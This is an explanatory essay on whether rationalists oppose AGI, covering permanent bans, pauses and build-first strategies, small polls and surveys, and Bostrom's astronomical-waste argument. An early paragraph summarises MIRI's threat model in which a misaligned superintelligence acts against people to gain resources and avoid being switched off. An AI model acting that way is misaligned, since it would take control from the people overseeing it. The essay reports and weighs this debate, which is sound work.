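# Do rationalists oppose AGI? Support for building it safely, pausing it and never building it

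## What does it mean to be for or against AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People who worry about AGI usually do so because it might lead to superintelligence. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* gives the common reasoning: an AGI could take over building better AI, would do it faster than people can, and so might become a superintelligence quite soon.

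Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or humanity as a whole intend. A system that pursues something else is misaligned, even if it answers questions politely.

The rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong, the blog Astral Codex Ten, and their meetups. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009. Rationalists share an interest in probability, cognitive bias and reasoning well. The community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good, but many people belong to only one of the two. Outsiders mostly know the rationalists for the claim that advanced AI could kill everyone.

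Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the reasoning behind the claim in *The Problem* in 2025. *The Problem* argues that engineers train modern AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, and that training shapes a system's behavior without reliably determining its goals. A superintelligence with an unintended goal would achieve more of it with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. People use resources and might try to switch it off, so it would have reason to act against them even if it didn't hate them. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A review in Lawfare judged the central thesis unproven because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would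 actually win, or what will happen before the first superhuman system arrives. Writers in the field use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

### Four questions that "for or against" runs together

That argument is about what happens if people build a superintelligence with present methods. Someone who accepts it sounds like an opponent of AGI, but the argument leaves open whether AGI should ever exist, when, who should build it, and under what conditions. A person can answer any one of these questions without having settled the others.

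Objections to AGI differ on whether it matters who builds it. *The perpetual technological cage*, a post on LessWrong, supposes for the sake of argument that the laboratories solve alignment well enough to keep a superintelligence under their control. It still objects, because the United States or China would then hold that power over everybody else. MIRI thinks it hardly matters who the builder is, because it expects a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques to kill everyone, including its maker. Both oppose building it now, but solving alignment would answer only MIRI's objection.

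It can also be unclear what someone opposes. On 3 September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill with Representative Greg Casar, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Most people would call the first of these AGI. Axios noted that on the same day OpenAI released a model whose capabilities, according to the company's president, might qualify as AGI, so a literal reading of the ban could cover a product that already exists. The bill would also pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has rules and review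 procedures in place, so a voter who supports the bill might want the ban, the pause or both.

Five positions cover most of what people in this debate actually propose.

| Position | Should AGI ever exist? | When? | Who builds it? | On what conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | No | Never | Nobody | None would be enough |
| Conditional halt | Possibly | After the halt ends | Supporters differ | Proof of safety, or scientific consensus on it; for some, public consent as well |
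| Regulated or slowed development | Yes | As fast as the rules allow | Any developer that meets binding standards | Testing and approval, as with new medicines |
| Build-first strategy | Yes | Before careless developers get there | The most safety-minded developer | Mainly that developer's own safeguards |
| Accelerationism | Yes | As soon as possible | Anyone | Few or none |

Supporters of the build-first strategy want careful people to reach AGI before careless people do. In some versions, the careful group would then use the first aligned AGI to carry out a "pivotal act", a single action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. The strategy differs from accelerationism, though the two can look alike, because its supporters consider the risk of a dangerous AGI an emergency and accelerationists do not.

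The rows of the table overlap. A regulator that demands evidence nobody can supply has effectively imposed a halt, and a halt whose condition can never be met is a permanent ban. Stop AI, a protest group, campaigns for a permanent ban largely because, it argues, no experiment could show that an AGI will stay safe forever. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI* reports a similar path for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who spent at least five years convinced that researchers could make AI safe and then lost that belief. Strictly speaking, a person who objects only because control is impossible holds a conditional view but thinks the condition can't be met. Stop AI also argues that human thought should always remain at the forefront of intelligence, an objection that would still apply if alignment were solved perfectly.

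### Three people who agree about the danger

A 2026 poll asking whether AI development should stop would record the same answer from someone who wants AGI built once it is safe and someone who never wants it built. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both protest outside an AI company that year. Each thinks there is about a one in three chance that the present race ends in human extinction, and each wants the training of more powerful models to stop immediately. Forty years later, the halt has held, and researchers have a theory that predicts a system's goals from how it was trained. Independent teams have checked the theory and found no flaws. Ruth now supports going ahead, because she has wanted the medicine and the science all along. Daniel accepts the theory but is still opposed, because he thinks people should run their own affairs and he does not want to hand the future to something smarter.

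Ruth's view is close to MIRI's. *The Problem* says no one should build superintelligence "at minimum until a scientific consensus exists" that humanity can build it without destroying itself, and MIRI asks on its home page for an internationally enforced moratorium "for as long as necessary". Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute, said in an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking about an international agreement on dangerous AI that he thinks it would be great if people built a superintelligence at some point.

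Mei also puts the danger at one in three, and she would vote for a worldwide halt. But she gives governments perhaps a one in twenty chance of agreeing to it, and she expects that otherwise some reckless company will get to AGI first. So she joins a frontier laboratory (a company that trains the most capable AI models) because it has a strong safety team, hoping that a careful leader would bring the danger down to one in four. Ruth thinks Mei's laboratory might increase the danger instead, because one more serious competitor strengthens race dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to give up safety for speed. They agree about how dangerous the present race is, but disagree about how likely a halt is and how one more careful laboratory affects everyone else. Knowing someone's estimate of the danger therefore doesn't help much in predicting whether they will protest against a frontier laboratory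 or work at one.

### Tegmark's two camps

People kept asking the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, whether he was "a boomer or a doomer". He tried to draw a more useful distinction in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, an October 2025 post on LessWrong. The post divides the people who work on AI safety into Camp A, "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, "don't race to superintelligence". Members of Camp A typically think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. Members of Camp B think racing is bad, for reasons ranging from loss of control and extinction to tyranny.

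Tegmark drew his evidence from two public statements. In 2023, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI signed a warning that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2025, a statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it can be made safely. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) covered the statement's unlikely mix of signatories. Tegmark says he offered the statement to the chief executive of every American frontier company and none signed.

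A missing signature is a poor guide to what someone thinks. Tegmark mentions an employee of a leading company who would have signed but feared for his career. An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that colleagues could sign without fear, but gave other reasons for not signing, namely that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a prohibition would probably drive companies or nations to work in secret. Another commenter, who had signed the 2023 warning, liked the new statement's safety condition but rejected its condition of public support, arguing that the smallpox vaccine and seat-belt laws had also been unpopular. These objections are not a good reason to count either commenter as a supporter of racing.

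The sharpest reply came from a commenter who writes as Raemon, who pointed out that Camp B combines "never build it" with "don't build it until it can be done safely", which is the difference between Daniel and Ruth. Others answered that Tegmark was right to group them together because the live question is whether to race under present conditions. On that question, one wrote, the two groups "give the same prescriptions within the actionable timeframe". Another added that legislatures can lift bans, so nobody gains from arguing now over "stop for twenty years" versus "stop for good". A supporter of the campaign group PauseAI considered PauseAI and Stop AI to be on the same team.

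That is mostly right about the headline demand but less so about the details, which already show the eventual aim. Stop AI wants a new federal agency whose members must believe that controlling an AGI is impossible, so the agency could never certify that Ruth's condition had been met. MIRI proposes an "off switch": governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on who can order a shutdown. Ruth could accept that for forty years and then ask for permission to restart. Some people would most like to wait until superintelligence is safe, but would rather build it anyway and try to make it safe than never build it. As one commenter noted, they have a reason to refuse any measure that would make superintelligence unlikely ever to exist. When another reader said they knew of no one in the "never" camp, the replies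 offered two examples, Stop AI and the philosopher Émile Torres, one of the rationalists' best-known critics.

Some of the argument was about sincerity. One commenter proposed a third group, C, of people who are unsure whether alignment or a halt is the better bet and want both to get enough resources. Another comment replied that "C is fake" because the people who talk this way at conferences mostly support racing in practice, and their professed position gives it cover. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a LessWrong post that appeared within days, makes a milder version of the same accusation. It distinguishes people who honestly try to make the transition go well despite a race from "Type 3" people, who want status and have convinced themselves that they must get there first because they will do it most safely. The post says that working alongside Type 3 people makes the honest ones reluctant to say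 in public that a halt would be good.

People in both discussions offered only personal impressions, and these conflict. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* said they had talked to several people who seemed quite sincere, and who had followed the whole argument that alignment is difficult but found parts of it unconvincing, though they had biases elsewhere. A participant in the Tegmark thread objected to the word "fake", arguing that you cannot describe a group by what is true of most of its members. The accusation is still worth keeping in mind because it is the only claim in the exchange that readers can test against the laboratories' conduct.

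Other readers thought two camps were too few, and some disliked being asked to pick a side. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* recasts the camps as plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build aligned superintelligence later, and Plan 2 is to make things go well if the race continues. A person can support both, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that even people with more faith in the second should fund the first, because it receives so much less money. One reply to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* complained that Tegmark had missed a coherent position, which is to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case it fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Mei holds roughly this position. Another commenter once believed in building superintelligence "before someone evil" but gave that up on realising how hard alignment is, and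 now helps both camps despite expecting Camp B to fail. Tegmark's division captures a real disagreement about what to do this year but reveals little about what people ultimately want.

### Two opposite accusations

Critics who lump these positions together have managed to accuse the rationalists of hating technology and of worshipping it.

The first charge usually comes from people who favour faster development. According to *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House AI adviser, called the October 2025 statement a "Stop AI" letter, as though declining to build a superintelligence meant giving up all AI. Krishnan has also said he does not expect AGI any time soon, so it is hard to see what he would lose under the prohibition. But Tegmark, in his post, looks forward to powerful, controllable AI tools that do science and cure diseases. In *Why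 don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares address "our fellow technophiles", say they share the hope of one day befriending strange artificial minds, and argue that rushing to superintelligence would ruin that hope.

The charge fits some of the rationalists' allies better. Stop AI wants to destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It would also cap the training of any neural network at about a trillion operations, which an ordinary laptop can perform in seconds, so the limit would rule out nearly every neural network in use. These measures would leave little AI, though the group says it does not necessarily want to ban all of it.

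The opposite charge is that rationalists want AGI because it would let them live forever. It comes mainly from Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for a cluster of beliefs they find in Silicon Valley, including rationalism and effective altruism. The T stands for transhumanism, which Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an article critical of the label, explains as the belief that people should develop technologies to enhance themselves, even to the point of living "indefinitely long lives". According to Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori Center's Émile Torres warns about tech billionaires' ideologies* (2025), Torres said in February 2025 that visions of a post-human utopia were driving risky ventures such as Stargate, the huge data-centre project that OpenAI leads. But in a *Washington Post* essay described by Futurism, Torres also warns, much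 as MIRI does, that a superintelligence could cause human extinction because nobody could predict or control what it would do.

A version of the second charge also comes from inside the movement. The person who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that most of the movement's money and influence was in Camp A, and blamed investments in Anthropic or "wishful techno-utopian thinking". Another user responded with a poll of 39 forum readers that leaned away from Camp A, and the reposter replied that the people with the money had not taken part.

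Either charge could be true of some people, and those who share the hope behind the second can still want different things done now. Ruth might support the halt because she longs for a cure for ageing, and a misaligned superintelligence would end that hope along with everything else. A less patient seventy-year-old with the same hope might prefer to take the risk. It would take surveys to find out how many rationalists resemble Ruth, and how many Daniel or Mei.

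## How many rationalists oppose AGI?

There is little evidence on how many rationalists oppose AGI. The most direct poll of rationalists had about 30 voters, and the community's large surveys mostly cover other topics. The small polls roughly agree that few rationalists want AGI never to exist and that many want to stop building it for now, provided everybody else stops too.

### Thirty voters on LessWrong

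*Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, polled readers on 21 policies, ranging from subsidising superintelligence everywhere without regulation to never building AGI. It was a response to people at each extreme of the AI debate claiming that rationalists were at the other. Because LessWrong had no built-in tool for polls, each policy was a separate comment that readers could mark "agree" or "disagree". Another eleven comments covered personal conduct, such as paying for AI or working at a laboratory.

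After three days, the author summed up the voting. A pause now, "if it is done globally", had the most support. Voters also strongly supported making AI progress very slow through heavy regulation, pausing after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and pausing if AI began to speed up AI research greatly, for example tenfold. They gave only moderate support to shutting AI down for decades until a radical change, such as genetic enhancement of human intelligence. The author reported near-zero support for a pause by one country alone, a pause in response to mass unemployment, or a ban on AI agents, and strong opposition to never building AGI.

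A policy that scored "near zero" probably still had some supporters. LessWrong shows agreement as a net score, so a policy that half the voters like and half dislike ends up near zero. The site also gives established users' votes more weight, so the scores don't show how many people agreed.

The most informative comparison is between the global pause and the pause by one country, because the two comments differ only in who else has to stop. The global pause ranked first, while the one-country pause either divided voters or drew little interest. This fits the views of Ruth and Mei, who both want a worldwide halt but disagree about what to do without one. A petition for the United States to stop alone could therefore lose much of the support that a treaty would get from the same people.

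Voters could agree with as many policies as they liked, and the author thought they were agreeing with any policy they considered good, even if it wouldn't be enough. Someone like Daniel, who wants a permanent ban, could also vote for the global pause. Someone who fears AI just as much might reject the Chernobyl trigger because, as one reader pointed out, a dangerous system could go undetected, leaving no visible disaster to react to. The only comment that separates Daniel from Ruth is "Never build AGI (Stop AI)", and it's a flawed test. The label ties the policy to one protest group, so a reader who wanted a permanent ban but disliked Stop AI's other demands had a reason to click "disagree". It also leaves unclear whether voters should assume that researchers have solved alignment.

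The author concluded that extreme critics were wrong to think either that rationalists want to accelerate AI in order to live forever or that they want no AGI at all. The voters' answers are stronger evidence against the second view than the first. They do suggest that rationalists don't want acceleration, but nobody asked the voters about living forever, and someone who badly wants to live forever can still vote for a pause. The author also warned that the roughly 30 volunteers could be very unrepresentative.

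### Thirty-nine voters on the Effective Altruism Forum

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum answered a poll with an almost identical list of policies, which later came up in the argument over Tegmark's two camps. Each voter chose a single point on a line from acceleration everywhere to never building AGI, so the results give percentages of voters, which the LessWrong voting can't. The headcounts and error ranges below are calculated from the published percentages.

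| Position | Share | Voters out of 39 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 | 6–27% |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 | 15–41% |
| Pause after a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 | 11–36% |
| Other regulation | 31% | 12 | 19–46% |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 | 1–17% |
| Accelerate in a safer US laboratory | 5% | 2 | 1–17% |

The intervals are wide because only 39 people voted. Thirteen percent is five people, and one more like-minded voter would have made it 15%. The usual formula for sampling error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of voters. This gives √(0.13 × 0.87/39), or about 5 percentage points, and going roughly twice that far in each direction gives a range of 2% to 23%. The formula is unreliable for small shares in small samples. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives 6% to 27%.

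Even that range is valid only for a random sample of the forum's readers, and the 39 were people who happened to see the poll and cared enough to answer it. No formula corrects for that, because nobody knows how the readers who didn't answer would have voted.

It's still fairly safe to say that a permanent ban on AGI is a minority position on the forum. If half of the forum's readers wanted AGI never to exist, a random draw of 39 would contain five or fewer of them about once in 800,000 tries, so luck can't explain the result. Selection bias could explain it only if opponents of AGI were much less likely than other readers to vote. People with strong views usually seem more eager to answer polls about them, though. It's unclear whether the minority is a twentieth or a quarter of readers.

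The middle voter chose a pause after some event or threshold. But the poll put a many-sided question on a single line, and its author admitted that voters might have averaged several opinions to pick a point. Someone who wants a global treaty, opposes stopping unilaterally and would meanwhile like careful companies to lead doesn't fit at any one point on that line. The author later wrote that a future version should offer the option of pausing at AGI.

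A voter's position on the line may reflect their view of current policy but not their view of AGI. One person chose the neutral option, "no regulations, no subsidy", and was the most favourable to acceleration of everyone who had voted by then. In a comment, the voter explained that this was a policy for the present, because today's AI seemed about as risky as smartphones. For more capable systems, they favoured liability rules and economic rights for the AIs themselves, such as owning property and making contracts.

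Both polls were worst at measuring support for the build-first strategy. The nearest option was to accelerate AGI in a safer American laboratory with "subsidy, no regulations". Many people who want a careful company to build AGI first also want regulation, and Mei would vote for a worldwide halt ahead of either. The two votes for acceleration in a safer laboratory are therefore almost no evidence of how many effective altruists support building first, and people who voted for the global pause on LessWrong may also support it.

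The same author ran even smaller forum polls about risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with mass loss of life was 15%, from 12 responses. The median answer to how high the probability of doom would have to be to make developing AGI unacceptable was 1%. Some of these questions drew only five to seven answers, so the numbers may mean very little. Still, the answers fit a conditional view. Respondents think the danger is many times higher than they would accept, which is a reason to stop, but they would have reason to start again if it fell to a level they accept.

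### Working at the laboratories

The voters who wanted a pause mostly accepted some involvement with AI companies. On LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* found relatively strong agreement that it is acceptable to take a safety job at either a "safer" or a "less safe" laboratory. Voters thought it acceptable to pay for AI but not to invest in AI companies. The author's summary gives no result for capabilities jobs, which involve making the models more powerful.

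The forum's poll on personal conduct had 27 voters. Between 18 and 20 of them (67% to 74%) accepted working at an AI laboratory in some capacity, with the range due to votes that fell between two marked positions. About half of that group accepted capabilities work, and the other half thought the work should be in safety. Roughly 26% of all voters thought it wrong to invest in AI, 15% to pay for it, and 7% (two people) to use it at all.

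About a third of voters in the poll on conduct thought it could be acceptable to take a job making AI more powerful, while only two of the 39 voters in the poll on policy wanted acceleration. The poll's author suggested that the gap might exist because one question was about what is permissible and the other about what would be best. A vegetarian can likewise think her friends are entitled to eat meat without contradicting herself. Mei's reason for joining a laboratory could also explain the gap. People disagree about whether such jobs reduce the danger, but neither poll provides evidence on this.

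### Alignment researchers in 2024

The largest survey with a direct question about slowing down dates from the spring of 2024, when the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 self-described alignment researchers. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development. Another version of the write-up put the share at over 60%.

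Respondents rated the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development" on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The word "currently" is useful because it keeps readers from taking the answers as permanent opposition to AGI. The "or" makes the answers harder to interpret, because someone who wants every large training run to end tomorrow and someone who would settle for much slower progress under regulation could both agree strongly. The statement also doesn't specify who would pause, which the LessWrong vote a year later suggests matters a great deal.

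Some of the respondents' other opinions also don't suggest a group opposed to AI. They generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might also advance capabilities. They also disagreed that making AI more capable and making it aligned were mutually exclusive. Berg and colleagues guessed that the respondents thought capabilities were already advancing so fast that alignment work would add little to the speed. Most respondents, however, thought the field was not on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, which is a reason to want more time.

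The survey also included questions about personality and morality. When the company used the answers to predict the researchers' opinions, the best single predictor of their view on a pause was how much they valued liberty. The write-up suggested asking next how researchers would react to a government-enforced pause. That's a good suggestion, since someone can approve of a pause without approving of the inspections and penalties needed to enforce it.

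AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents through a post on LessWrong and gave $40 to charity for each eligible one. One LessWrong user, who quit the questionnaire partway through because they found it long and badly phrased, doubted that the results described alignment researchers as most people imagine them. The user expected the sample to lean toward junior and less involved people with time to spare, and thought others would be put off answering because a little-known commercial company was running the survey.

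The company's reply was somewhat persuasive. Its respondents included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Redwood Research. About 80% had funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. The company also noted that $40 for a roughly 15-minute questionnaire is $160 an hour, so a busy person who gives to charity had a decent reason to take part.

That answers the charge that the respondents weren't real researchers, but they may still have been unusual ones, since one respondent at OpenAI is enough to put it on the list of employers. With a sample of 125, the two-thirds figure has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which still leaves a majority in favour. Selection is a bigger problem, because people who read LessWrong often enough to see the post may be keener on a pause than alignment researchers who don't, and the survey provides no way to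 check. Recruiting through LessWrong is less of a flaw for the question of what rationalists think, as the sample may well be a better guide to rationalists who work on alignment than to alignment researchers as a whole.

Respondents to the survey also had to predict their fellow researchers' answers, and they were wrong on several questions. They thought their colleagues saw safety and capabilities work as incompatible and expected AGI within five years, but most colleagues thought neither. In a companion survey of about 250 effective altruists, respondents similarly overestimated how promising the rest of the movement considered work on AI risk. Insiders' reports that "everyone" at a conference privately supports racing, or privately wants a ban, therefore deserve some scepticism.

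### What the censuses can tell us

Volunteers have run LessWrong's own census in most years since 2009. It had 3,083 respondents in 2016, 558 in 2023 and 279 in 2024. It's the best available description of who the rationalists are, though it again covers only people who chose to answer.

The 2024 respondents had an average age of 32. About half lived in the United States, and 92% were male at birth. Thirty-seven percent worked in or studied practical computing, such as programming, and another 15% worked in or studied AI. When asked whether they were members of the AI alignment community, 24% said yes, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no. For effective altruism, 26% said yes, 31% "sorta" and 43% no. A survey of alignment researchers or effective altruists therefore misses a large part of the community, and that part may have less settled opinions about AGI.

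Fifty-nine percent of rationalists in the census used language models such as ChatGPT at least daily, and only 3% had never used one directly.

Many of them also thought that humanity was in serious danger. The median respondent gave a 30% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The middle half of the answers ran from 10% to about 65%, a wide range for a community with a reputation for doom. The median is far below the 90% or more that MIRI's leaders give for extinction unless governments step in, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the census question included pandemics and nuclear wars and excluded an AI that took control and left most people alive. The question was also awkwardly worded. One respondent, who quoted it while the census was open, complained that it used two negatives in asking how likely humanity was to "NOT make it to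 2100 without any catastrophe". Some of the high answers could have come from optimists who misread it.

In the census, 5% of respondents had signed up for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, or were finishing the paperwork. Another 25% wanted to sign up but hadn't got around to it or couldn't where they lived, and 30% didn't want to. The hope of a much longer life is more common among respondents than in most places, but the answers don't show whether the people who hold it want AGI to arrive earlier or later.

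None of these results shows whether rationalists want to stop building AGI. The census organiser's plans help explain why the census might leave that question out. *2024 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2024) proposed shortening the questionnaire from about 150 questions to fewer than 100, and its draft of the extra politics section had only one question. The organiser wrote that politics didn't interest him. The following year's plan, *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025), removed the questions about language models and said most of the politics section might go too. When that census opened, one respondent asked why it had no questions about attitudes to language models. The organiser answered that he had cut them after an experienced surveyor advised him to stop at 70 questions. The census closed in January 2026, with an analysis due later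 that month.

The blog Astral Codex Ten has surveyed a much larger sample. According to its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025), 5,975 people took the survey that year, and about 5,500 of them let the blog publish their answers for anyone to analyse. With that many respondents, a result of 13% would have a sampling error of less than one percentage point. Not all of the blog's readers are rationalists, but researchers could limit a survey of this size to respondents who say they are and still have a large sample.

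### Leaders in 2026, and the public

A newer survey covers people with more influence, but it doesn't show how many rationalists oppose AGI either. In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend an invitation-only summit on existential risk let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones.

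The organisers asked which problems should get more of the community's effort, not whether development should stop. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on the danger that people would use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, respondents leaned very slightly toward less effort on the danger of a misaligned AI taking over. They may still worry about misalignment, since the question was about additional effort and misalignment already gets a lot. The answers suggest that even if alignment were solved, many of these people would still have a serious objection to how someone might use AGI. One respondent wanted a separate category for a slowdown, pause or moratorium, and would have given it "much more".

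Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the guest list favoured one circle of organisations. One critic listed MIRI and PauseAI among the schools of thought outside that circle, but an attendee replied that about half of the schools listed had decent representation. A group that leaves out some of the best-known supporters of a halt is a poor sample for measuring support for one.

The American public's views look broadly similar to those of LessWrong voters, as far as the two can be compared. In a survey of about 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for this position, so the survey's wording deserves scrutiny. The 64% also combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it is proven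 safe with people who never want it built, so it can't show whether the public wants AGI eventually more or less than rationalists do. The result does make it less plausible that rationalists are eccentric for wanting to hold back superintelligence, as a popular story has it, though their reasons may be unusual.

### What the numbers support, and a better survey

The claim that rationalists as a group want AGI never to exist contradicts the only poll of them on the question. It is reasonable, but less secure, to say that most rationalists favour a pause. The evidence comes from about 30 voters in 2025 and about 125 researchers in 2024, and both groups came through LessWrong. If LessWrong attracts people who already like the idea of a pause, both results will be too high for the same reason, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody has measured how many rationalists support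 the build-first strategy. The number could be small, or it could include a good share of the people who voted for a global pause and would work at a laboratory in the meantime.

A short set of questions could do much better, if each one settled a single point:

1. Suppose independent scientists agreed that an AGI could be built without endangering humanity. Should anyone ever build it?
2. Would you support a halt to the development of more powerful AI now, if all the major countries took part and could check on one another?
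3. Would you support the same halt if only your own country took part?
4. If no halt happens, does it make the world safer or more dangerous when a safety-minded company tries to reach AGI first?
5. What evidence would be enough to end a halt, and who should judge it?

Ruth and Daniel would disagree on the first question and agree on the second. Mei would agree with Ruth on both but disagree with her on the fourth. The survey should ask the first question separately about AGI and superintelligence, and define each term, because some people would welcome a machine as good as a skilled human but oppose one that was far better.

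The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. LessWrong could email a random sample of accounts active in the past month, send reminders, and publish the response rate. If people who needed three reminders gave the same answers as those who replied at once, selection bias would be less of a worry. The questionnaire should also ask whether respondents work for a frontier laboratory or own shares in one, since people often charge that money shapes opinions in this community, and this would be easy to check.

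## Should AGI ever be built, if it could be made safe?

Ruth would want AGI if researchers could make it safe, but Daniel still wouldn't. The best-known argument on Ruth's side, from 2003, is that delay causes enormous losses but safety matters far more. Some arguments on Daniel's side are that AGI could never be safe, while others would apply even if it were.

### What people hope a safe AGI would do

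About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by enormously speeding up medical research. His examples include regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, killing every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy, and returning old people to youthful health. The hope is to end involuntary death, so anyone who didn't want a longer life could refuse treatment.

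AGI might also protect people from other catastrophes. An aligned superintelligence could help counter new biological weapons and advise governments on how to avoid wars. Bostrom expects the danger from technologies other than AI to grow, so he thinks a world that gives up superintelligence would still be dangerous.

The largest hoped-for benefit is to people who haven't been born yet. If humanity survives and spreads into space, they will make up nearly everyone who ever lives, and advanced technology might determine how many of them there are and how well they live.

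### Why delay is costly and safety matters more

The stars are using up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many possible lives are lost while humanity waits to settle space:

1. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With technology that engineers had already outlined, each star could power about 10⁴² computer operations per second.
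3. A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸.
4. If a life lasts about a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second costs around 10²⁹ lives, after some generous rounding.

Bostrom also gives a lower estimate for people who doubt that a computer program could be a person. It assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, which still comes to more than ten trillion possible lives lost for every second of delay.

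Bostrom argues that these numbers, which seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible, are a reason to put safety ahead of speed, because humanity might never settle space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically delay technology by years or decades, so a small change in the chance of settling space matters far more than a small change in the date. He claims that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

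The paper doesn't show the calculation, but a simple one gives the same answer. Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives to settle space, *T* the number of years for which it could then use the stars, and *V* the value of each of those years. The expected value of the future is *p* × *T* × *V*. Now suppose that a delay of *d* years raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. The expected value becomes (*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *d*) × *V*. The two are equal when

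*d* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01).

If *T* is one billion years, which is low for a galaxy, the break-even delay is ten million years when the delay raises the chance of survival from 99% to 100%, and almost twenty million when it raises the chance from 50% to 51%.

*V* cancels out because it multiplies both the loss from waiting and the benefit of surviving, so the answer is the same whether a second of delay loses 10²⁹ lives or ten trillion. The answer does depend on how long the future could last and on several disputed assumptions.

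One assumption is that creating a happy person is good in the same way as helping someone who already exists. Another is that future lives would be worth living. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, since a civilisation able to settle our supercluster of galaxies could probably provide at least tolerable conditions.

The argument also works only if people care almost as much about the distant future as about the present. If the value of the future shrinks by 1% for each year of delay, raising the chance of survival from 50% to 51% justifies a delay of only about two years. Bostrom writes that some discounting of future goods wouldn't change his conclusion, but the rate would have to be tiny to justify a delay of anything like ten million years. Many philosophers think the rate should be zero, on the grounds that a person's pain isn't less bad because it happens later.

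Finally, the calculation leaves out the risk of waiting. If each year of delay carried a one in 10,000 chance that something other than AI would destroy humanity, the same one-point improvement would justify waiting only about 200 years. That is more than enough for Ruth's forty-year halt, but the ten-million-year figure shouldn't be taken as a recommendation.

*Astronomical Waste* is about technology and space settlement in general, so applying it to AGI requires believing that humanity can't achieve most of this future without AGI, or would be much less likely to. Given that belief, the argument implies that a long halt would sacrifice little of the future's value, while a permanent ban would sacrifice an enormous amount. If AGI is necessary for the larger future, Daniel's ban would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would permanently deprive humanity of most of its potential,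 even if everyone under it lived well.

Daniel can reply that people could settle other stars without AGI, and the lower estimate of ten billion humans per star doesn't require simulated minds. He might also argue that nobody is harmed by never having existed, so an empty galaxy isn't a tragedy for anyone.

### If only people now alive count

Many people share Daniel's intuition about those who never exist. Philosophers call a view "person-affecting" if it holds that what matters is what happens to people who exist now or will exist anyway, and that the absence of extra people is no loss. Bostrom considered such a view in *Astronomical Waste*. If nobody then alive would reach the distant future, extinction would deprive the world's six billion people of about 40 years each, on average. Bostrom thought this a very great disaster, but comparable in scale with world poverty and disease. But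 if some living people might live long enough to benefit, speed becomes important, because the old will die while they wait.

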